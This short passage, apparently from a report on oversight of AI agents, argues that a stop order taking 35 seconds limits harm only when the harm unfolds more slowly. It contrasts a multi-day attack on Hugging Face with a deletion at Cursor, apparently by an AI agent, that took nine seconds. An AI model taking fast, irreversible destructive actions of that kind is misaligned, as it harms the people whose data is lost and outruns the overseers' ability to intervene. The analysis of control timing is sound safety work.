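A stop order limits the damage whatever the diagnosis, but only when the harm takes longer than the response. The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so they don't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. The attack on Hugging Face continued from 11 to 13 July, which would have left plenty of time to stop most of it. A stop order would have come too late for Cursor's deletion, which took nine seconds.
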